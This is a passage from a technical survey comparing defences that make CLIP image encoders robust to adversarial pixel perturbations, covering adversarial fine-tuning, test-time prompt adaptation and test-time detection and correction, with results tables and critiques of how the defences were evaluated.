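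The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. Under AutoAttack, plain AdvFLYP was 10.6 points better than TeCoA on cars and 7.7 better on food, but 4.0 worse on pets and 8.4 worse on satellite images. Web captions often name dishes and car models, which may explain the first two results. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, which probably helps TeCoA on pets.

AdvFLYP changes both the images and the loss, so the table alone can't show which of them matters. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports two experiments that kept ImageNet's images. In one, a vision-language model wrote a caption for each image. Contrastive training on these captions beat earlier methods, but by less than training on web pairs did. In the other, each caption was the class name in a fixed sentence, and the contrastive loss brought no improvement. A batch can contain several dogs of the same breed,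 and the loss then pushes each picture away from the other dogs' captions, which are also correct for it. Both informative text and varied images seem to help, and the contrastive loss needs text that distinguishes the images.

In this comparison, TGA-ZSR, the attention-based method on which SAFT builds, kept 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure conflicts with the 28.89% that Zhang and colleagues measured with different training images. AdvFLYP's accuracy fell by less than 2 points between the two attacks, so its result is less likely to depend on a weak attack.

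Training at 1/255 gives little protection at larger budgets. At 4/255, plain AdvFLYP kept 4.15% under AutoAttack and TeCoA 2.49%.

### Combining text and embeddings

CARE (collaborative adversarial robustness fine-tuning using embedding alignment) is meant to combine the benefits of TeCoA and FARE in one encoder. Nguyen and colleagues train two copies of CLIP side by side on ImageNet, one with TeCoA's loss and the other with FARE's, each on its own attacked images. An extra term in each loss keeps the copies from diverging. The TeCoA copy is also trained to match the FARE copy's embeddings of clean images, and the FARE copy is trained to match the TeCoA copy's similarities between clean images and class names.

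The final encoder is a third set of weights that gradually follows the average of the two copies. After every training step,

$$\theta_{\text{CARE}}\leftarrow0.999\,\theta_{\text{CARE}}+0.001\cdot\frac{\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+\theta_{\text{FARE}}}{2}$$

Only this encoder is deployed, so classifying an image takes no more compute than with CLIP. CARE needs ImageNet's labels for its TeCoA half, but no labels from the defender's task.

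With ViT-L/14 and training at 4/255, CARE's average accuracy across the 13 datasets was 62.2% on clean images, 47.7% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 34.5% at 4/255. It led FARE by 1.1, 1.8 and 2.1 points respectively. Without the tumour dataset, where FARE's score means little, the lead at 4/255 grows to 3.5 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, CARE scored 47.1%, also beating TeCoA's 44.3%.

Most of the robustness on new tasks seems to come from the embedding-preserving half. At the end of training, the FARE copy averaged 33.3% at 4/255 and the TeCoA copy 28.4%, which is lower than TeCoA trained alone. The average of the two copies did better than either. Averaging weights over many training steps may itself improve an encoder, so comparing CARE with a FARE encoder averaged in the same way would help show what the labels contribute. CARE also used a higher learning rate than the FARE and TeCoA encoders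 in the ViT-L/14 comparison. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained all the methods with the same settings on ViT-B/32, CARE still led FARE by 2.1 points under attack and 1.5 on clean images.

CARE is better on average, but not for every task. Among the larger encoders trained at 4/255, FARE had higher clean accuracy than CARE on cars (63.8% against 48.9%), flowers (58.1% against 48.8%) and aircraft (22.0% against 14.0%). When trained at 2/255, FARE also had the higher clean average, 67.0% against 63.6%. The influence of ImageNet's class names appears to make CARE lose some of the detail that separates closely related classes.

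### Attacked images from the start of training

The methods so far all repair an encoder that was originally trained without attacked images. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the beginning. They used the same contrastive matching of images and captions as AdvFLYP and added a loss for generating captions. Their data came from DataComp-1B, a filtered set of more than a billion web images, and they mixed the original captions with machine-written ones in equal parts. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then kept it fixed.

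Adversarial training often needs five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues began with small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size in pixels | Attack | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 steps, 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 steps, 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 steps, 8/255 | 128 million |

Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The encoder processed 5.76 billion images, counting repeats, over 2,000 times as many as FARE used in its two passes through ImageNet.

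The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results averaged over nine datasets outside the ImageNet family. TeCoA and FARE are the ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 4/255, and the evaluation again used the pair of APGD attacks.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 73.0 | 56.3 |

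ΔCLIP was more than twice as robust as FARE and had the same clean accuracy as the original CLIP. On cars, its accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE. On ImageNet, it was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet labels.

Such a large gain probably isn't due to the bigger encoder alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-g/14, which is larger still, kept only 41.8% on ImageNet at half the budget. Switching to web data isn't enough either, since AdvFLYP's million pairs brought only a few points. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of images makes an encoder lose what it had learned about other images, and that training on attacked images of almost everything reduces this loss. Wang and colleagues also attribute the weaker results of TeCoA and FARE to overfitting on ImageNet.

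The evidence that scale reduces the loss of clean accuracy is strong, but it does not show that the loss is gone. ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than the 2021 model it matches and was trained on different data. Different data alone can change clean accuracy a lot. For example, an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scored 89.6% on cars, 11.7 points more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Measuring how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training would require a model with ΔCLIP's encoder trained on the same data without attacks, which the comparison does not include. That model would probably beat ΔCLIP on clean images.

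Despite its web-scale training, ΔCLIP did poorly on satellite images. Its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP, and its accuracy under attack was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE. A defender whose images are rare on the web can't rely on web-scale training.

Few defenders could afford to train such a model, but they could use one that someone else published, and Wang and colleagues said they would release their weights. More recent methods, including AdvFLYP and CARE, return to fine-tuning existing encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses COCO, which is smaller than ImageNet, for its more complex scenes and richer text. It reports higher average robust accuracy than existing methods at 2/255 and 4/255.

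### Where the supervision comes from

An encoder trained without class labels can still get supervision from captions. A caption such as "my new red convertible" identifies the object without using a fixed list of classes. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what such text contributes by training CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, with the same architecture, dataset and training configuration. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's embeddings reflected object categories and written text more strongly, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles.

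FARE uses no captions itself, but it inherits what CLIP learned from 400 million of them because its training targets are the original CLIP's embeddings. If FARE were applied to an encoder that had learned mainly about colours, it would make that encoder's representation of colour robust.

Labels also enter these methods less visibly:

| Method | Training signal | Other use of labels |
|---|---|---|
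| FARE | The original CLIP's embeddings | ImageNet's classes determined which images it contains; benchmark results guided the choice of learning rate |
| AdvFLYP | Web captions | Accuracy on labelled TinyImageNet images decided when to stop training |
| CARE | ImageNet labels and the original CLIP's embeddings | ImageNet's classes determined which images it contains |
| ΔCLIP | Web and machine-written captions | Early experiments, probably on labelled benchmarks, guided the choice of losses |

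The choice of learning rate matters for a defender without labels. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two rates on the small encoder. The lower one gave 4.2 points more clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets, and the higher one gave about 5 points more robustness on ImageNet. They chose the lower rate because of its benefit on the labelled zero-shot datasets. A defender who could evaluate only on ImageNet might well have chosen the higher rate.

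The choice of images is easier to change. FARE can train on any images, and Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. An operator with unlabelled satellite images from a trusted source could train on those and might avoid much of the collapse on EuroSAT. Clean accuracy there would still be roughly capped at the original CLIP's 62.6%, because FARE also preserves CLIP's mistakes.

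## Can prompts be adapted to each test image to resist attack?

The defender can leave CLIP's weights unchanged and adjust the prompt for each test image as it arrives, instead of fine-tuning one encoder to use on all images. The adjustment itself needs no labels because it relies on how consistently the model classifies altered copies of the image.

Shu and colleagues introduced this technique, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), in 2022 to improve accuracy on unfamiliar images, not to resist attacks. Several defences now build on it.

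### Tuning a prompt on a single image

TPT first makes altered copies of the image, or views, for example by random cropping and flipping. A typical batch has 64 views, including the original. CLIP classifies all of them. Some crops miss the object altogether, so TPT keeps only the views with the most confident predictions, often the top tenth. It then averages their class probabilities and measures how undecided the average is. As Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) write it in *R-TPT*, the objective is to minimise

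$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c,\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}p^b$$

where $B$ is the set of views that TPT kept and $p^b$ is the list of class probabilities for view $b$. The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It is low here only if the views are confident and also agree with one another.

The text encoder represents the words "a photo of a" as four vectors, which can take values that match no real words. TPT takes one gradient step on these vectors to lower the entropy. This moves the text embeddings of all the classes, which shifts the boundaries between them. TPT then classifies the image with the new boundaries and restores the original prompt before the next image.

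In Sheng and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TPT raised average clean accuracy on eight datasets from 53.2% to 55.2%. Under PGD at 1/255, it raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 3.6%.

### When the wrong class is the confident one

TPT uses confidence as a sign that a prediction is right, but this fails on attacked images. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.046 in similarity is enough for a probability of 99%, and PGD can easily give the wrong class such a lead.

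Suppose an attacked cat picture gets 99% for "dog" and 1% for "cat". Two crops of it each get 70% for "cat", because the attacker computed the perturbation for exact pixel positions, which cropping shifts. TPT keeps all three views. Their average is 47% "cat" and 53% "dog", so the quickest way to lower its entropy is to favour "dog", even though two of the three views were right.

Sheng and colleagues trace the problem to one part of the objective. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two terms:

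$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\Big[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy of each view on its own, and the second measures how far each view is from the average. In the example, 0.691 = 0.426 + 0.265. Minimising the second term pulls the two good crops towards an average that the attacked original has distorted. The R-TPT defence drops the second term and minimises only the first.

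Let $z_b$ be the lead of "cat" over "dog" in view $b$, divided by the temperature, and let $p_b$ be the probability of "cat" in that view. The derivative of a single view's entropy with respect to $z_b$ is $-p_b(1-p_b)z_b$. For a very confident view, $p_b(1-p_b)$ is close to zero, so the view has little influence on the prompt. The table shows how strongly each view pushes the prompt under the two objectives, omitting the common factor of 1/3.

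| View | Cat | Dog | Push under TPT | Push under R-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 1% | 99% | 0.001 towards dog | 0.045 towards dog |
| First crop | 70% | 30% | 0.025 towards dog | 0.178 towards cat |
| Second crop | 70% | 30% | 0.025 towards dog | 0.178 towards cat |

If a prompt change shifts the lead of "cat" equally in all three views, TPT moves towards "dog" and R-TPT towards "cat". But R-TPT's objective only strengthens each view's existing prediction, so it also reinforces the error if most of the views it keeps predict "dog".

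### Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging views

Changing the text prompt leaves the image's embedding where the attacker put it. R-TPT therefore doesn't rely on the original image for the final answer and takes a weighted average of the predictions for all 64 views. A view's weight depends on how similar its embedding $f_i$ is to those of its $K$ nearest neighbours among the other views, $\mathcal N_i$:

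$$r_i=\frac1K\sum_{k\in\mathcal N_i}\cos(f_i,f_k)$$

A softmax turns these values into weights. Sheng and colleagues found on ImageNet that an attacked original image was so unlike its own crops that its weight was close to zero.

Their ablation on ResNet-50 separates the contributions. It gives average accuracy in per cent on the eight datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | Attacked |
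|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average of views | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Weighted average of views | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain average and prompt tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning | 53.7 | 45.8 |

A plain average of views, without tuning, provides 38.9 of the 43.4 points gained under attack. Adding prompt tuning to the weighted average gains only 1.5 more points under attack, but it also restores 2.1 points of clean accuracy. The ablation doesn't compare the two entropy objectives with averaging in place, so the benefit of dropping the second term is unclear.

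With ViT-B/16, R-TPT averaged 61.1% clean accuracy over eight datasets, almost the same as undefended CLIP's 61.4%, and 41.2% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The second figure is inflated because the attack evidently did nothing on the aircraft dataset, where every method, even undefended CLIP at 23.9%, had exactly the same accuracy with and without it. Replacing R-TPT's aircraft result with the 10.5% that another team measured at the same budget lowers the average to 39.6%.

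R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. With 16 views instead of 64, it took 0.20 seconds and lost one point of robust accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human actions.

Later methods also try to identify the most trustworthy views. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores each view's quality and uses the scores for both tuning and the final prediction. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to find informative parts of the image that the attack has not disturbed. With ViT-B/32, it reports robust accuracy 5.0 points higher than R-TPT's.

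### TAPT moves the image embedding as well

TAPT, which Wang and colleagues published a few months before R-TPT, can place learned vectors in the image encoder as well as the text encoder. Tuning the vectors in the image encoder changes the image's embedding, so the defence can try to directly reverse some of the attack's effect on it. The results below are for the version with separate vectors for the two encoders, which was the most robust.

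For each image, TAPT makes 63 random crops and flips, adds the original and keeps the most confident tenth. It then minimises the entropy of their average prediction, exactly as TPT does, so it is exposed to the same confident errors. A second part of the loss is meant to counteract them. At each layer $l$ of the image encoder, Wang and colleagues compute the mean $m_l$ and variance $v_l$ of the selected views' embeddings and measure how far they are from a stored set $s$ of ImageNet statistics:

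$$D(s)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|m_l-m_l^{s}\|_1+\|v_l-v_l^{s}\|_1\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. With one set of "adversarial" statistics and one of "clean" statistics, the whole loss is

$$H(\bar p)+\alpha\,D(\text{adv})+(1-\alpha)\,D(\text{clean})$$

with α = 0.5. The "adversarial" statistics come from running CLIP on ImageNet with a prompt trained on attacked images, and the "clean" ones from using an ordinarily trained prompt. The idea is that an attack pushes the encoder's internal values away from their usual range, and that pulling them back doesn't require knowing the class.

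TAPT's starting prompt comes from 100 epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet's labels, and its two sets of statistics were computed with prompts that also rely on those labels. With ViT-B/16, the starting prompt alone averaged 22.7% accuracy on 11 datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255. One step of TAPT raised this to 48.1%. It also raised average clean accuracy by 10.4 points, and clean accuracy on ImageNet was 65.8%, close to that of undefended CLIP. The adaptation added 0.165 seconds per image on an A100 GPU.

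TAPT did comparatively well on satellite images, although its reference statistics come from ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 48.3%, up from 17.2% for the starting prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tested letting TAPT carry its adapted prompt over from one image to the next. Resetting the prompt every 32 images, instead of after each one, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9% to 51.6%, but lowered the average on the other ten datasets from 47.9% to 44.5%. Without any resets, accuracy fell to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the others. The attacked images caused this drop even though they were not designed to corrupt the prompt.

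### TAME mixes several prompts

TAME replaces TAPT's single prompt with five "expert" prompts and a small network, the router, that decides how much of each to use for a given image. If the router gives expert $e$ the weight $\pi_e(x)$, the prompt for image $x$ is

$$\tilde P(x)=\sum_{e=1}^{5}\pi_e(x)\,P^e,\qquad \sum_e\pi_e(x)=1$$

TAME tunes both the experts and the router at test time. Two extra loss terms stop the router from always choosing the same expert and the experts from becoming copies of one another. Like TAPT, TAME starts from prompts trained adversarially on ImageNet, but it uses 256 views per image instead of 64.

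In an ablation on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 25.3% without adaptation, 30.5% with the entropy loss alone, 57.6% with the alignment loss alone and 61.7% with both. Aligning the embeddings therefore raised robust accuracy far more than making predictions confident. However, ImageNet is the most favourable test of alignment because the reference statistics also come from ImageNet.

The next table compares the methods' average accuracy (%) on 11 datasets under the same conditions, using ViT-B/16 and attacks at 1/255. Wang and colleagues reported these results in their work on TAME.

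| Method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| TAPT's starting prompt | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 54.1 |

R-TPT uses no surrogate data, yet it was about as robust as TAPT under PGD. TAME's lead over TAPT under AutoAttack comes entirely from ImageNet. On the other ten datasets, TAPT averaged about 53.7% and TAME 53.4%. TAME's mixture of prompts seems to help mainly on ImageNet, which supplied the labels.

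TAME's average clean accuracy was 63.4%, and it added 0.171 seconds per image on an H200, a faster card than the one used for TAPT. Larger attacks weaken TAME considerably. At 4/255, its average accuracy under PGD was 18.3% after one tuning step and 28.8% after four.

### RITA compares sets of views with sets of prompts

*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called RITA. It represents an image by 64 views and each class by several prompts (four by default), with class descriptions from a language model. It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections of points as closely as possible overall.

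Each view $n$ has a weight of 1/64 and each prompt $m$ a weight of 1/4. Matching a view with embedding $f_n$ to a prompt with embedding $g_m$ costs $1-\cos(f_n,g_m)$. A plan $T$ says how much of each view's weight goes to each prompt, and the distance between the image and a class is

$$d=\min_T\;\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\big(1-\cos(f_n,g_m)\big)-\lambda h(T)$$

where $h(T)$ is the entropy of the plan and rewards spreading the weight. The predicted class is the one with the smallest distance. With only one prompt per class, there would be only one possible plan, and the result would be the same as averaging the similarities over all views. The gain from optimal transport must therefore come from matching different views to different descriptions. The attacked original stays in the calculation, but with only 1/64 of the weight.

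RITA also stores confident views from earlier test images, grouped by predicted class, and compares new images with them. This gives it more information than a single image would, but an attacker who sends many images could fill the store with wrongly labelled views. The same kind of risk led Wang and colleagues to reset TAPT's prompt.

On eight datasets with ViT-B/16, RITA had 62.0% clean accuracy and 52.7% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 1/255. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 35.0%. Zhu and colleagues list 53.2% clean accuracy for undefended CLIP in this experiment, but their values for the eight datasets are identical to those Sheng and colleagues report for ResNet-50. Sheng and colleagues report 61.4% for ViT-B/16, so RITA's real gain in clean accuracy is probably less than one point.

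A plain average over views reached 51.6% in the same test at 1/255, 1.1 points less than RITA and 1.1 points more than R-TPT. RITA took 1.76 seconds per image. It also used different settings for some datasets; for example, it omitted class descriptions for EuroSAT with ViT-B/16. A defender without labelled task data couldn't check whether such changes help.

### None of the reported attacks clearly targets the adaptation

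The table sets out the main ViT-B/16 results. The robust accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the budgets, attacks and datasets differ.

| | R-TPT | TAPT | TAME | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Budget | 4/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| PGD steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Clean accuracy | 61.1% | 65.8% (ImageNet only) | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 41.2% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
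| Seconds per image | 0.58 (on UCF101) | 0.165 added | 0.171 added | 1.76 |
| Attack computed through the adaptation? | No | None described | None described | No |

Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that real attackers have the public model but don't know the defender's algorithm. This choice can affect the results substantially. A TeCoA encoder with 33.4% clean accuracy scored 13.1% under attack at 4/255 in one experiment and 32.2% in another, probably because the first attack used TeCoA's own weights and the second used those of the original CLIP. In the second experiment, R-TPT scored 36.6% under attack and FARE 40.3%, so FARE was more robust even against an attack that ignored both defences. R-TPT was much more accurate on clean images, with 57.1% against FARE's 42.2%.

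The AutoAttack results for R-TPT, TAPT and TAME are another warning sign. AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than PGD did for undefended CLIP and for TAPT's fixed starting prompt, but all three adaptive defences were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. Similarly, R-TPT with ViT-B/16 at 4/255 kept 41.2% accuracy under Sheng and colleagues' 100-step attack but only 33.1% under Zhu and colleagues' seven-step attack. Attacks that fit the undefended model more closely may transfer less well to crops and new prompts. If so, a test that uses a stronger attack on plain CLIP is weak evidence of how these defences would perform against an attacker who targets them.

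Zhu and colleagues include one attack that they call adaptive because it is "aware of augmentation strategies". RITA kept 53.4% accuracy under it, slightly more than under ordinary PGD, and undefended CLIP kept 6.1%, compared with 1.8% under PGD. The attack was therefore weaker than PGD, even against a model with no defence. An attacker who knows how RITA works could instead average the gradient over random crops and backpropagate through the prompt update, which is differentiable.

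## Can an attacked image or its embedding be detected and corrected?

Other test-time defences change the image or its embedding instead of the prompts. Most disturb the incoming image, for example by adding noise or blurring it, and measure how its embedding changes. If the change looks typical of an attack, they apply a correction. Neither step needs labels or training, although some settings depend on labelled data.

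The detection step protects accuracy on clean images, because they can be left uncorrected. In tests by Malik and colleagues on 12 datasets, AOM, a defence that corrects every image it receives, had 50.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP.

### Attacking the attacked image

Xing and colleagues' defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), relies on τ, the sensitivity measure they also applied to fine-tuned encoders. It is the distance that random noise moves an embedding, relative to the embedding's length. They computed τ for 100 images from each dataset, before and after a PGD attack at 1/255. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per colour value, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability", because the embedding hardly moves even though the attack has put it in the wrong place. With stronger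 noise, the movement of attacked images' embeddings grew disproportionately.

TTC uses this effect to decide which images to correct. For each image, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw random noise $\delta^0$, with every colour value between −4/255 and 4/255, and compute τ.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, classify the image with the noise added and stop.
3. Otherwise, start from $\delta^0$ and take $N$ steps of PGD that push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, with no colour value changing by more than 4/255.
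4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, with more weight on later ones, and classify the image with this average added.

In symbols, the weighted average is

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}w_i\,\delta^i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\beta i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}e^{\beta j}}$$

where $\delta^i$ is the perturbation after $i$ steps. With β = 2 and two steps, the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the last step dominates.

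In the third step, the defender runs the label-free attack on the embedding of an image that someone may already have attacked. This moves the embedding away from its current position but not towards any particular destination. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that the embedding may therefore leave the wrong region without returning to the right one. The optimisation clearly helps, though, since TTC with two PGD steps reached 39.17% robust accuracy at 1/255, whereas random noise of the same size with no PGD steps reached 3.86%.

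That figure is an average over 16 datasets, under ten steps of PGD computed on undefended CLIP. Clean accuracy averaged 59.75%, 1.76 points below that of undefended CLIP. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, TTC's robust accuracy was 20.63% and its clean accuracy was 55.99%.

The average loss on clean images is small, but the effect varies widely between datasets. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 10.30 points with two counterattack steps, from 59.69% to 49.39%, and by 25.69 points with five. On pets, it fell by 22.7 points with five steps. On EuroSAT, it rose by 10.65 points, which makes the average loss smaller. Random noise alone produced the same rise, so the counterattack contributed nothing to it.

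Changing from two steps to five also requires knowing the attack's strength, which a defender wouldn't know. Xing and colleagues found that too few steps fail to counter a strong attack, while too many damage weakly attacked images. They recommend no more than three steps when the attack's strength is unknown, so the result at 4/255 probably overstates what TTC would achieve in practice.

Later studies measured lower robustness for TTC. Malik and colleagues got an average of 32.4% on 12 datasets, compared with 40.6% in the original results at 1/255 on the same datasets. Part of this gap may come from scoring, since they attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports 24.5% for TTC on all 16 datasets with the larger ViT-B/16 encoder. Its TTC results with ViT-B/32, the encoder TTC was designed for, average about 31%.

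### One threshold for every dataset

The threshold on τ determines how many images TTC corrects. Xing and colleagues varied it with two counterattack steps and attacks at 1/255:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63 | 4.56 |
| 0.10 | 61.46 | 18.14 |
| 0.15 | 61.00 | 31.84 |
| 0.20 | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| 0.30 | 54.18 | 43.89 |
| 0.40 | 47.75 | 44.52 |

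If the threshold is low, most attacked images pass as clean, but if it is high, the defence also counterattacks clean images. A threshold of around 0.2 is the best compromise on average, but not in every case.

TTC's τ threshold of 0.2 is too low for CIFAR10. Its clean accuracy there was identical to that of random noise, which suggests that practically every clean image had a τ above 0.2 and escaped the counterattack. Many attacked images evidently escaped it too, because raising the threshold to 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36%. On ImageNet, 0.2 is too high. The large loss of clean accuracy shows that many clean images are already counterattacked at that threshold, and raising it to 0.4 would increase robust accuracy by only 2.5 points.

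False stability therefore shows only when an attacked image is compared with clean images of the same kind, so no single value of τ indicates an attack. A defender with a trusted set of unlabelled task images could measure τ on them and set a suitable threshold without knowing any classes, but a defender who receives one image at a time from an unfamiliar task would have no such set to measure.

### Why would an attacked image hold still?

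Xing and colleagues offer a first-order explanation. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every colour value. For small random noise $n$,

$$f(x+n)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,n$$

so the embedding moves by about $\|J(x)\,n\|_2$. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is the product of $\partial L/\partial f$ and $J(x)$. It therefore moves the image along a path on which the encoder responds especially strongly. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions and has only a tiny component along that path. A clean image hasn't been moved along any such path, they argue, so noise can affect it more. They conclude that $\|J(x)\,n\|$ is larger for the clean image than $\|J(x')\,n\|$ is for the attacked image $x'$.

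The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument as it stands. Random noise has a tiny component along any one direction, for clean images as much as for attacked ones. If every colour value receives independent uniform noise between −η and η, the average squared movement is

$$\mathbb E\,\|J(x)\,n\|_2^2=\frac{\eta^2}{3}\sum_{j,i}J_{ji}(x)^2$$

Attacked images can move less only if the encoder's derivatives are smaller overall where the attack ends. That may be true, since a ten-step attack could well finish where the encoder's output has levelled off, but the formula doesn't imply it, so someone would have to measure it.

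A first-order approximation also can't explain the effect of stronger noise. It predicts that doubling the noise doubles the movement, but the movement of attacked images grew disproportionately. ReACT-CLIP uses this change in behaviour between weak and strong noise as its signal.

### ReACT-CLIP: how strongly to correct, and whether to correct at all

The defence by Malik and colleagues changes the embedding and leaves the image as it is. It starts with two probes. The defender adds weak Gaussian noise to one copy of the image and stronger noise to another, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Let $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ be the distances that the embedding moves. The relative drift is

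$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}(x)-d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)}$$

Neither distance alone sorted images reliably by the strength of the attack, but $r$ rose with the attack budget on all 12 datasets. The defence uses it to set the noise for the correction:

$$\sigma(x)=0.03+0.042\,r(x)$$

The defender now makes ten new copies of the image with noise of this strength and averages their embeddings. The average is called the anchor. The idea is that noise disrupts the attacker's carefully aligned perturbation, so the noisy copies tend to lie closer to the original class. Strong attacks need more noise for this, which is why σ grows with $r$. Because the anchor may not have moved far enough, the defence continues past it in the same direction:

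$$f_{\text{out}}=f(x)+\alpha\,\big(f_{\text{anchor}}-f(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=2$$

With α = 1, the result would be the anchor itself. With α = 2, the embedding goes twice as far.

Finally, a gate selects either $f_{\text{out}}$ or the original embedding. Relative drift, $r(x)$, identifies strong attacks well but often fails to distinguish weak ones from clean images. The gate therefore adds a second measure, $J(x)$, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class probabilities for the image and those for a slightly rotated, blurred and recoloured copy. This is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two lists of probabilities from their mean. The gate selects $f_{\text{out}}$ only if $r(x)+J(x)$ is at least 0.7.

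### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and the prompts for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate of an image's embedding is its similarity to "cat", and the second is its similarity to "dog". A clean cat picture has the embedding (0.80, 0.60). An attack moves it to (0.60, 0.80), so CLIP classifies the picture as "dog". These numbers are invented, and real CLIP similarities are much smaller.

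Weak noise moves the attacked embedding by 0.10 and strong noise by 0.30. The relative drift is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.10 = 2, which is enough to open the gate without the second measure. The correction uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042 × 2 = 0.114.

To keep the arithmetic short, take two noisy copies instead of ten, with embeddings (0.88, 0.47) and (0.42, 0.91). One of them looks like a cat and the other like a dog, and their average is (0.65, 0.69). The answer depends on how far the defence goes in this direction:

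| α | Corrected embedding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | (0.60, 0.80) | dog |
| 1 (the anchor) | (0.65, 0.69) | dog |
| 1.2 | (0.66, 0.67) | dog |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.58) | cat |

The same operation can cause a clean image to be misclassified. Suppose another cat picture has the embedding (0.72, 0.69) and noise blurs its features, so the anchor is (0.69, 0.68). At α = 2 the corrected embedding is (0.66, 0.67), and the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". If this picture has $r$ = 0.3 and $J$ = 0.02, the gate stays shut and the answer remains "cat". A weakly attacked picture might also have $r$ = 0.3, but its class probabilities are likely to change more under a small rotation. If $J$ = 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and the defence corrects the embedding.

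### Results that hardly depend on the attack budget

Malik and colleagues compared ReACT-CLIP with TTC and with AOM and DefendCLIP, the two defences from which it takes its correction. AOM uses a fixed noise level and no gate, and DefendCLIP adds a gate based on $r$ alone. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 12 datasets for ViT-B/32 under a ten-step PGD attack computed on undefended CLIP.

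| Budget | Undefended CLIP | TTC | AOM | DefendCLIP | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.52 | 62.57 | 50.60 | 62.70 | 65.38 |
| 1/255 | 3.40 | 32.35 | 55.86 | 47.42 | 58.47 |
| 4/255 | 0.07 | 23.31 | 49.62 | 46.85 | 61.04 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 9.74 | 30.83 | 28.14 | 59.92 |
| 16/255 | 0.02 | 5.52 | 13.33 | 10.64 | 59.83 |

The gate protects clean images with little overhead, and ReACT-CLIP loses only about one point on them. AOM corrects every input, so it nearly matches ReACT-CLIP against weak attacks. The two differ much more at large attack budgets, where the fixed corrections are too small.

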